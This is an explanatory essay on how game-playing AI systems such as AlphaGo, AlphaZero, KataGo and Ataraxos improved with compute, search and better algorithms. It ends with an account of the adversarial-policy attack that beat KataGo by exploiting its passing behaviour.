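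Jones also writes that each step up in board size quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points. The coefficients he prints for his fitted curve imply that the compute only about doubles and the gap widens by only about 270 points, though they do agree with his slope and his factor of seven.

Jones found no "spikes" in performance as compute or board size grew, though he had not known beforehand whether there would be any. A spike at some level of compute might have meant that the network had found a key insight. But his method could have hidden some spikes. Taking the best of many runs tends to smooth over a jump in any one of them, and with at most 21 snapshots per run, he could not have told a jump from a quick climb between two snapshots. Jones also warned that the smoothness might be specific to Hex and its simple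 rules.

His forecasts are better evidence. He fitted the curve to small boards only and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The error shrank exponentially as he added small boards to the fit. If larger boards had required some insight that smaller ones did not, these forecasts should have failed.

Jones also varied how much the finished networks searched during play. On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training could replace about a 15-fold increase in compute during play, down to a minimum search of a single position.

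Jones notes that a network with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. That lottery gives exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure as a baseline for judging AI agents. A slope of 500 is slightly steeper and gives the player with twice the compute a 70 percent chance of winning. Jones treated the resemblance as a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

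### The same rise on an hourly chart

Jones's straight line looks very different when the horizontal axis shows hours. Suppose the hardware runs at a constant speed, so that compute is proportional to training time t, and the rating follows

R(t) = 500 · log₁₀(t) + constant.

The rate of improvement is then 500 / (t · ln 10), or about 217/t Elo points per hour.

| Training time | Gain since minute 6 | Rate at that moment |
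|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0 | 2,171 Elo per hour |
| 1 hour | 500 | 217 Elo per hour |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | 22 Elo per hour |
| 100 hours | 1,500 | 2 Elo per hour |

On a chart of all 100 hours, the curve looks like a leap followed by a plateau because two thirds of the gain comes in the first 10 hours. But the program gains the same 500 points from every tenfold increase in training.

This is only an illustration, because the slope comes from Hex, and Go's may differ. AlphaGo Zero's curve may not even be straight against the logarithm of compute. But any line that is straight on that scale flattens in the same way on an hourly chart. With a slope of 220, the rate of improvement after t hours would be about 96/t. The plateaus in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore do not show that AlphaGo Zero's learning had distinct phases.

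The effect is extreme for 9×9 Hex. Jones's fastest network came within 50 points of perfect play in a little under three hours on one graphics card. By his fitted curve, random play is about 1,860 points below perfect play, and reaching perfection takes roughly 4,400 times as much compute as first improving on random moves. If a single run could follow that curve, it would start to improve after about two and a half seconds and cover half the distance within three minutes. The other half would take the rest of the three hours. (No single run does quite this, since the curve combines the best results of networks of different sizes.)

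A logarithmic time axis can mislead in the opposite direction. It stretches those first seconds into a long flat line, so the start of learning looks like a sudden turn.

### From losing every game to winning every game

How abrupt the rise looks also depends on how skill is measured. Most people follow game programs through their matches against champions, and those results change mostly within a narrow band of ratings around the champion's. By the Elo formula, a program scores about 9 percent when it is 400 points below the champion and 91 percent when it is 400 points above, so a steady rise of 800 points takes it from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game. At Jones's slope, that rise requires about 40 times as much compute.

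Human ratings span much more than 800 points. A program that climbs steadily from beginner level will lose almost every game against the champion for most of the climb. Someone who watches only those games will think it made no progress for a long time and then improved all at once.

AlphaGo's record shows this threshold effect. Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo Lee implies that his rating was roughly 3,500 on DeepMind's scale. At that rating, AlphaGo Fan would have scored only about 11 percent against him in October 2015, and AlphaGo Master would have won practically every game in January 2017. Even if this rough estimate is far off, AlphaGo went in fifteen months from a clear underdog against him to an opponent he had almost no chance of beating. AlphaGo Lee was an intermediate stage, with a rating between the other two.

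Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, also found that the pattern depended on the measure, though their programs learned two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, without self-play. The average score per game was a poor predictor of the results of larger training runs. They then treated each pair of programs as opponents, counted the higher score on the same game level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from these imaginary matches. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The line predicted results with up to 100 times as much compute.

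The rise in these studies thus looks smooth partly because they measure strength in Elo points. The smoothness is still real, since the Elo formula does not force ratings to rise in a straight line. But even when a program's rating rises smoothly, its results can change suddenly if success means beating a particular opponent or passing a fixed mark.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Jones had hoped to see his result tested in other games, and Neumann and Gros (2022) tested it in Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A player has at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times from different random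 starting weights, so that one lucky run could not decide the result.

They explained why a straight line on Jones's kind of chart amounts to a power law. The Elo system is equivalent to giving each player a strength γ, so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). The rating is then 400 · log₁₀(γ). If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute C, strength grows as

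γ ∝ C^α, with α = c/400.

In both games, playing strength followed a power law in compute with an exponent (α) of 0.55, so each tenfold increase in compute added 220 Elo points. This trend held until the networks approached perfect play. When every network had enough training, strength also followed a power law in network size, with exponents of 0.88 and 0.87.

These results support Jones on the shape of the curve but not on its slope. Neumann and Gros estimate that his Hex data correspond to an α of about 1.3. Doubling the compute gives a 70 percent chance of winning in Hex, where the slope is 500, but only about 59 percent in Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It might come from the games themselves, or from the networks, since Jones made his both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Either way, the Hex slope is not a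 reliable way to predict how fast a program will improve at another game, and the resemblance to a lottery looks more like the coincidence Jones suspected.

### When individual skills appeared

A rating combines all of a player's skills, so it could rise smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. Silver and colleagues looked for such skills in AlphaGo Zero's games by recording when it first played five well-known joseki (standard corner sequences) and which corner sequences it played most often at different times. After 10 hours of training, it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, when it was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, in which one player invades the corner at the 3-3 point. It later dropped that sequence for a new variation, so its repertoire kept changing while its rating rose.

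The most detailed evidence comes from chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined networks saved throughout training runs of a million steps to find out when they came to represent ideas that human players use, such as king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each idea, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the idea's value from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the network contains the information in an easily readable form.

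For many ideas, the probes did badly until about 32,000 steps and then improved rapidly. In a longer preprint with almost the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that accuracy in predicting Stockfish's overall assessment of a position began to climb substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. The timing was much the same in a second training run.

The network's choice of moves changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave roughly equal probability to every opening move. It then adopted the king's pawn opening, a longtime favourite of human players, within about 10,000 steps. The combined probability it gave to four standard replies to that opening rose from 20 percent to 80 percent between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues compare this burst of learning to the "phase transition" that other researchers had reported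 in language models.

How sudden the rise was depends on how training time is measured. Ten thousand steps are 1 percent of the run, but they add 40 percent to the training of a network that has had 25,000 steps. On a logarithmic scale, the rise looks quick rather than instantaneous.

A rapid change in moves need not reflect a sudden insight either. As in the toy example of tree search, a small lead in average value can draw most of the search to one move, and the network's probabilities can then shift to it too. A slight, gradual change in how the network values two moves could therefore quickly reverse its preference between them. McGrath and colleagues found that in one important position in the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs came to give one reply a probability of about 90 percent, while the other two came to favor a different reply just as strongly. These strong preferences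 seem to have meant little, since grandmasters consider the two replies about equally good.

Some of the burst did affect playing strength, however. McGrath and colleagues arranged 100-game matches between successive versions from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. The 64,000-step version then won 79, drew 20 and lost one, a lead of about 360 Elo points. The published result for the last match adds up to only 80 games, but the margin was smaller than in the earlier matches however the missing 20 went. If strength rose in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, every doubling of training would bring the same gain. Here the first doubling brought far more than the last, though draws and lopsided scores make the exact gains hard to measure.

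Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, reviewed the games before he saw the other results. He thought the version with 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version with 32,000 steps valued them well. Later versions improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed. Learning what the pieces were worth seems to have been important enough on its own to change the shape of the whole learning curve.

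The probes can show that information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. They may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept being tested. And a network might learn a concept gradually in a form that a simple probe cannot read, so that the probe's accuracy jumps only at the end. Kramnik's analysis and the match results make it unlikely that the whole burst was an artefact of this kind.

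Tian and colleagues built a test of 100 ladder positions, the long chases that AlphaGo Zero learned so late, and ran it throughout ELF OpenGo's training. They found no moment at which the program learned to read ladders. Its error rate fell while the learning rate stayed fixed, rose when they lowered the learning rate, and then fell again. The program still made mistakes late in training, and quadrupling the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced the errors without eliminating them.

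Ladders are hard for these networks because a single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the chase succeeds. A person follows the simple zigzag to its end, but Tian and colleagues suspect that the network lacks a structure suited to this and instead memorises particular cases. A program can become superhuman overall while it still lacks this basic skill. An early version of ELF OpenGo beat four top professionals 20–0, even though ladders were among the weaknesses that sometimes made its estimated chance of winning collapse mid-game. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), many Go networks make ladder mistakes, sometimes even with thousands of simulations per move.

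### How sudden steps could add up to a smooth rise

Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed a theory of language models that would explain how abruptly learned skills can produce smooth overall improvement. In their account, a model learns many separate skills, each one abruptly, starting with those it needs most often. How often each skill is needed follows Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in word counts, in which the nth most common item appears in proportion to 1/nᵃ for some constant a. With a = 2, for example, the ten most common skills cover about 94 percent of cases and the first hundred cover 99.4 percent. Each new skill brings a smaller gain than the one before, so thousands of separate steps blend into a smooth curve.

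Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested this idea on AlphaZero. Board positions in its games of Connect Four and Pentago follow Zipf's law, because every game passes through the opening while few games share any particular later position. The networks also predicted the results of common positions best, as the theory requires, even though these positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by calculation. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the finished programs chose their moves, both the frequencies of the positions and the relation between network size and strength changed.

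Neumann and Gros did not find the abrupt steps, however. The networks' errors grew gradually from common positions to rare ones, with no sharp line between what a network had learned and what it had not. The researchers think this is because one skill helps in many positions, so positions are not separate skills. The frequencies also do not fit the theory neatly, since its simplest version needs a to be greater than 1 and the measured values were about 0.8 to 1.0. The theory seems to be right about the order in which AlphaZero learns, but it is still unknown whether AlphaZero's smooth learning curves consist of many small jumps.

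In the same study, playing strength in checkers and in Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, rose smoothly with network size up to a point and then abruptly began to fall. Perfect play does not explain this reversal, because Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given the wrong prediction for the larger ones.

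Neumann and Gros trace the reversal to the way these games end. Players keep removing pieces, so many different games reach the same few nearly empty boards, and these simple endings become some of the most common positions in training. The largest Oware networks kept getting better at the endings, but after first learning the openings, they partly forgot them. The loss outweighed the gain, because a tree search can solve the endings without much help from the network, while good opening play depends on it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is weaker in checkers than in Oware. Games of Go and chess usually finish with many pieces still on the board, so they do not converge on a few common endings.

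## Did the gains come from compute, search or better algorithms?

A learning curve shows how fast a program improved but not why. The program may have used more computation or searched further ahead, or its designers may have found a method that gets more strength from the same computation. These causes overlap because search is an algorithm and also the main way such programs use computing power.

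AlphaGo Zero's three-day run is an extreme case, in which nearly all the training compute went to search. If a game lasted about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 1,600 simulations per move needed up to 1.6 trillion network evaluations. The weight updates covered only 1.4 billion positions (700,000 batches of 2,048). Even if updating on a position takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, search used several hundred times as much computation as the weight updates. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of the program's strength came from training compute and how much from search during training. Researchers can instead remove or change one ingredient and measure the difference.

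### Search during play

Silver and colleagues removed the search from the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The resulting player ran the network once per position and chose the move with the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move.

A gap of 2,130 points implies odds of 10^(2130/400), or about 211,000 to 1. Nobody could have observed such odds directly, because the weaker player would need hundreds of thousands of games to win one. The figure depends on opponents of intermediate strength, whose odds multiply:

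| Stronger player | Weaker player | Lead in Elo | Implied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | network alone | 89 | 1.7 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 31 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 627 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 327 | 6.6 to 1 |

The rating calculation fits all the results at once instead of going link by link, but it relies on the same assumption that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. A small error in the rating gap also changes the odds a great deal. If the true gap were 10 percent narrower, the odds would fall from 211,000 to 1 to about 62,000 to 1. The 211,000 is best read as another way of writing 2,130 Elo points, not as a forecast of match results.

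Without search, the network was only slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional 5–0. Lee Sedol's match implies that his rating was roughly 3,500, and the network would have won about 7 percent of games against a player at that level. The network alone was therefore probably of professional strength but not superhuman, and search during play took it past the best humans. The test may understate what the network had learned, because it used only the network's move probabilities and ignored its estimate of who was winning.

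The number of positions a program searches is a poor guide to how much the search helps it. In their 2017 chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. AlphaZero made up for this by concentrating on fewer lines and judging their positions more accurately.

AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish but did far more arithmetic on each, so its smaller search does not mean it needed less computation. Its four TPUs had a combined peak of about 370 trillion operations per second, or more than four billion for each position examined. Stockfish ran 64 threads, which at a typical speed of 3 gigahertz gave it fewer than 3,000 processor cycles per position.

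### Strong play without search

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, built a chess program that does not search through future moves. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest estimate. Against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2,895, a level few humans reach there.

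In a tournament among programs, the transformer rated about 2,300, while a version of AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move rated about 2,500. Without tree search, AlphaZero's network rated only about 1,620 when it followed its move probabilities and about 1,850 when it chose the move leading to the position it evaluated most highly. This supports the suspicion that AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 understates its network's strength.

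But the transformer's training still relied on search. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish label 15 billion moves, spending a twentieth of a second on each, or about 24 years in total on a single processor. The transformer learned to reproduce the results of that search in one step. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) later matched the transformer's strength with about 30 times less computation by changing how the network represents the board. Both results show that a network can store much of the benefit of search if the search has been done first.

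Search also produced every move target that AlphaGo Zero's network learned from. A fair test of self-play without search requires a program that uses no search in either training or play.

OpenAI Five is such a program. Berner and colleagues used existing learning methods at a very large scale, updating the program on about two million frames of play every two seconds. A more recent example plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid trained an agent that took first place on a public ranking of more than 5,000 players. They dropped several special techniques that earlier programs had used, including imitating human games, and kept a generic training loop that makes successful actions more likely.

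Straka and Schmid trained their agent on 260 billion time steps with a compute budget they describe as modest. Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* attributes this to a simulator that runs 10,000 times faster. The agent won 199 games and lost 70 against the two best human players, a lead of about 180 Elo points. The faster simulator does not fit neatly under compute, search or better algorithms, because it gives the learner far more experience from the same chips without changing the learning rule.

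Search seems to help more in other games. In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) credit new search methods for Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. The outcome of a chess position often depends on one exact reply, which a search can find and a quick judgement can miss. This may be why search helps so much in chess and Go and why programs for real-time games have managed without it.

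### Better networks and better training

The cleanest measurement of algorithmic gains in the AlphaGo project comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. Silver and colleagues compared two design choices that separated AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero used residual layers, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it, and this makes very deep networks easier to train. It also used a single network for both policy and value, while AlphaGo Lee used two.

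"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" compared four network designs, with or without residual layers and with policy and value in one network or two. It trained all four with the same loss on the same games, which AlphaGo Zero had generated after 72 hours of training, and gave each the same search and five seconds per move. Residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners.

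Together these changes add about 1,200 Elo points, or nominal winning odds of 1,000 to 1. That is slightly more than the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, though Master also had a new training method.

Even this experiment does not isolate algorithms completely. Running one network takes less compute than running two, so the joint network could do more search in five seconds. Silver and colleagues count this as part of the gain but think the main benefit is that one shared representation must serve two purposes. The training games also came from a program that already had the better design. In a full self-play run, the old design would have had to learn from its own weaker games, which could have widened the gap, though a longer run might also have narrowed it.

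The comparison between self-play and human games is harder to interpret. The network trained to imitate people correctly predicted 60.4 percent of the moves in a test set, a record at the time. The self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, had the same design, so the difference in training data explains why it won. But the human games already existed, while AlphaGo Zero needed enormous amounts of computation to generate its own. Self-play won partly because extra computation could produce better data, whereas it could not produce more games by human experts.

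Attempts to reproduce AlphaGo Zero show how much compute the method needed without further improvement. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who started the volunteer project Leela Zero in 2017, estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary consumer hardware. Leela Zero ran on volunteers' machines for more than three years. It also used games generated with ELF OpenGo's network, so its total compute is hard to compare with that of an independent run.

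ELF OpenGo used about 49 GPU-years before it became superhuman and about 74 in the complete run. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go program, surpassed ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the same type, or about 1.4 GPU-years. The often quoted 50-fold reduction in compute comes from comparing this with ELF OpenGo's complete run. At three dollars per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's run would cost roughly two million dollars and KataGo's about 37,000.

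KataGo's gains came from several changes. It searches deeply on only some moves and plays the others quickly, which produces more finished games for training the value estimate. It also learns to predict who will own each point on the board, so each game shows the network which parts of the board went well, not only who won. Another change lets the network combine information from the whole board at once.

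Wu removed the main techniques one at a time and found that each cut the required computation by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.65. Together, these factors multiply to 9.1. Features specific to Go account for a factor of about 1.55, and the general techniques for almost six. A further factor of five or six came from other differences from ELF OpenGo, such as starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. The ablations do not separate the effects of these differences.

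A 50-fold saving in compute can also be expressed in playing strength. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points, as Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four, then 50 times as much compute adds about 370. At the Hex slope of 500, it adds about 850. Neither slope comes from Go, but the calculation shows why better algorithms and more compute can look the same on a chart of strength against time.

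### What the hardware can explain

AlphaGo's hardware during play moved in the opposite direction from its strength.

| Version | Chips used during play | Elo rating | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs | 3,144 | about four weeks on 50 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | several months |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 40 days, with 64 GPUs for the weight updates and other chips for self-play |

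AlphaGo Master played with one-twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee but was rated 1,119 points higher, so the gain did not come from using more hardware during play.

Training compute is harder to estimate because DeepMind gave fewer details. McAllester's estimate implies that about 1,000 games were in progress at once during the three-day run. If each game occupied a machine with four TPUs, like the one used in matches, the run took about 12,000 chip-days, compared with about 1,450 for AlphaGo Fan's training. The 40-day run produced six times as many games as the three-day run and used a network twice as deep, so it needed perhaps twelve times as much computation. On these assumptions, training compute grew about a hundredfold between AlphaGo Fan and the final AlphaGo Zero, and by more if a TPU did more computation per day than the older GPUs.

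At 220 to 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, a hundredfold increase would add 440 to 1,000 points, and a thousandfold increase would add 660 to 1,500. The actual rise was 2,041. These rates come from smaller games, so the estimate could be badly wrong for Go. Still, like the ablation, it suggests that much of the rise came from better algorithms.

### Did AlphaGo beat the trend?

The same question arose in early 2016, after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that the result looked less like a leap after accounting for AlphaGo's hardware. Earlier programs had run on much smaller machines, so a chart of the best program each year mixed progress in software with a sudden increase in spending on hardware.

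The objection was reasonable. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, charts decades of computer programs' games against humans, with a warning that the hardware varies enormously. At one event in November 2014, less than a year before the match with Fan Hui, the programs ran on dual-core laptops.

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues rated DeepMind's AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. The distributed version that played Fan Hui scored 3,140, and a version on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs scored 2,890. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs they tested, scored 1,929 on 32 CPUs. The distributed version used more than 20 times as much hardware as the single machine but scored only 250 points higher, about a fifth of its lead over Crazy Stone.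 With a single GPU, AlphaGo scored 2,181, still above Crazy Stone.

The lead can also be converted into years. Amateur Go players rank themselves in kyu grades, which count down to 1, and then in dan grades, which count up. One grade corresponds to about one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player places before the game. The single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones and won 77 percent of the games. By computer-go.info's convention, that handicap is worth three and a half grades, so AlphaGo was at least that much stronger.

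Handtalk, the leading program at the end of 1997, was at about 6 kyu on the same chart. In 2015, Crazy Stone held a rank of 6 dan on a Go server. That is a gain of eleven grades in about 18 years, or 0.6 a year, although ranks on different servers and in different countries do not match exactly. Three and a half grades would take almost six years at that pace, or three and a half years at the faster pace of roughly one grade a year that followed the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. AlphaGo was therefore several years ahead of the trend on comparable playing hardware.

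Brundage's argument is stronger if it counts the hardware used for training. AlphaGo Fan had used about four GPU-years before its first match, and it had a large professional team and Google's resources. Older Go programs had nothing similar, so there is no trend showing how well a program with that much training and staff should play. We can't tell whether AlphaGo was on such a trend or above it.

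The history of computer Go also makes it doubtful that one can subtract the gains from hardware and call the rest algorithmic progress, because how much the hardware helped depended on the algorithm. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs because nobody knew how to turn the extra speed into better play. Monte Carlo tree search made the extra speed useful, and it could also run on many processors at once. From late 2014, neural networks let Go programs benefit from graphics cards.

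### Ataraxos and DeepNash

A newer comparison is between two self-play programs for Stratego that had very different budgets. Each player has 40 pieces, including ranked soldiers, bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces are, but not what each piece is until it fights. A player can arrange the pieces in about 10^33 ways, far too many for the methods that had worked in poker.

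DeepMind's first attempt at Stratego was DeepNash, which learned by self-play and chose its moves without search. It won 84 percent of its games against human experts on the online platform Gravon, according to *Stratego Master*. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it had ranked among the top three players there. However, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that earlier efforts fell short of the top humans. Both statements can be correct, since a player can rank in the top three on Gravon without beating world champions.

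Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. That score of 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, though 20 games leave a wide margin of error. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). The *Nature* paper on the program appeared on 30 September 2026.

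The design has three main networks, described in chrisg777's (2025) notes on a guest lecture by Sokota. One chooses the initial arrangement of pieces, and another chooses moves and estimates the chance of winning. These two learn together through self-play. The third, the belief network, estimates which pieces the opponent is likely to have, given what has happened on the board.

Before a move, Ataraxos uses its belief network to sample several plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. For each candidate move, it uses the move network to play on for some turns in each arrangement, then averages its estimates of the resulting positions. It shifts its move probabilities towards the candidates with higher averages, with a penalty for straying too far from its original policy. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could search from the true position, Ataraxos has to search from guesses about it.

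With hidden information, a change that beats the program's current strategy may also lose to an older one, so self-play can cycle through strategies without improving. To address this, Sokota and colleagues made large changes to the strategy early in training and small, careful ones later, according to the *Ars Technica* report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

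The same report gives the training hardware and costs:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 1,024 TPUs for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week |
| Belief network | none | 4 GPUs for four days |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices | a few thousand dollars |
| Search during play | no | yes |

Ataraxos used 128 GPU-days and DeepNash at least 61,000 chip-days, a ratio of about 500 or more. The chips differ, so this ratio doesn't measure the difference in computation, but Ataraxos cost roughly a thousand times less. It played 34 times fewer games, and each game cost about 30 times less, partly because Sokota's team wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on graphics cards. Newer chips probably helped as well.

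It is harder to say why Ataraxos plays better. It differs from DeepNash in its learning rule, simulator and use of search, and a match against a human champion can't separate their effects. Search may also partly explain why Ataraxos needed less training. Jones found that in Hex, extra computation during play could replace some training, and a program that searches can likewise play as well with a weaker network.

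Some of the match conditions favoured the human. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew this, so he could look for weaknesses from game to game. Another former world champion considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. But luck plays a larger role in Stratego than in Go, because a player's starting arrangement may happen to work well or badly against the opponent's. According to technews (2026), *見えない駒を読むAIが、Strategoの最強人類を崩した*, the researchers attribute the single loss partly to such luck; luck must also have contributed to some of the wins.

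According to InternetUA, the method also beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a version with fewer pieces, and the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests uses in negotiation and cybersecurity, but those fields lack the fixed rules and fast simulator that made the low cost possible.

### Which cause mattered most in each program

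The answer depends on the comparison. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee mostly because it had a better network and training method, but without search during play it would probably have lost to Lee Sedol. The table gives the most likely main cause for each comparison, with a confidence estimate.

| Program | Compared with | Main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | older Go programs | neural networks combined with tree search | high for play on similar hardware |
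| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | better network and training method, with more training compute | fairly high |
| AlphaGo Zero | the best humans | search during play, guided by the trained network | high |
| AlphaZero in chess | Stockfish | more accurate evaluation, learned with very large training compute | fairly high |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess player | AlphaZero's network without search | training on the results of Stockfish's search | moderate, since the networks also differ |
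| OpenAI Five | earlier Dota programs | training compute | fairly high |
| KataGo | ELF OpenGo | better algorithms | high |
| Ataraxos, training cost | DeepNash | fewer games and a faster simulator | high |
| Ataraxos, playing strength | DeepNash | probably search, together with the new learning rule | low |

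## What weaknesses were found in superhuman Go programs?

Go programs still had known weaknesses after they surpassed the best human players. They misread ladders, for example, and made mistakes in a few very complicated openings. Programmers fixed these problems one at a time, and nobody had a general method for beating a top program consistently.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program solely to beat it. They presented the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* at a machine-learning conference in 2023. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though a beginner can beat the second program.

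### Training a program to beat one opponent

The program being trained is called the adversary, and its opponent, a copy of KataGo with fixed weights, is called the victim. The adversary starts with random weights and learns much as AlphaZero does, but only from positions where it is the adversary's turn to move. If it also learned from the victim's moves, it would partly learn to imitate KataGo.

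The adversary also searches differently. AlphaZero's search uses one network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when both players are the same program. The adversary's search uses the adversary's network to guide its own moves, and it samples KataGo's replies from the move probabilities that KataGo's network gives. The adversary can therefore run KataGo's network on any position, but it has no access to the weights.

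This method treats the victim as if it played without looking ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's visits, the number of positions it examines per move. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need up to 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version that needs less computation.

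An adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers first trained it against a weak early version from KataGo's public archive. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, they let KataGo search, increasing the amount in steps to 131,072 visits. By then the adversary had to win three quarters of its games to move on.

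Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that could beat KataGo but would lose to players whom KataGo beats easily. A win over KataGo alone would not prove that KataGo has a special weakness, since a better training method might have produced a stronger player.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

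The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It took one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, and left a few hopeless stones scattered in KataGo's area. Then it passed, KataGo passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily.

These games used automatic scoring based on the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go. The scoring removed the opponent's stones inside KataGo's territory only if the groups around them would survive any number of enemy moves in a row without a reply. KataGo's groups did not meet that standard, so the stones stayed on the board. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo got almost nothing for its huge territory and lost to an opponent with one corner.

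KataGo's network badly misjudged these positions. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by 135 points on average, but KataGo would lose by an average of 86 points if its opponent passed.

The attack drew criticism when the team published it in 2022 in the first version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. In an online discussion of the paper, several Go players objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. Some suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules and was playing to win under those. Wang replied that KataGo had trained on the rules used in the attack, among others, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. One critic then checked the definitions and withdrew the claim that the rules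 differed.

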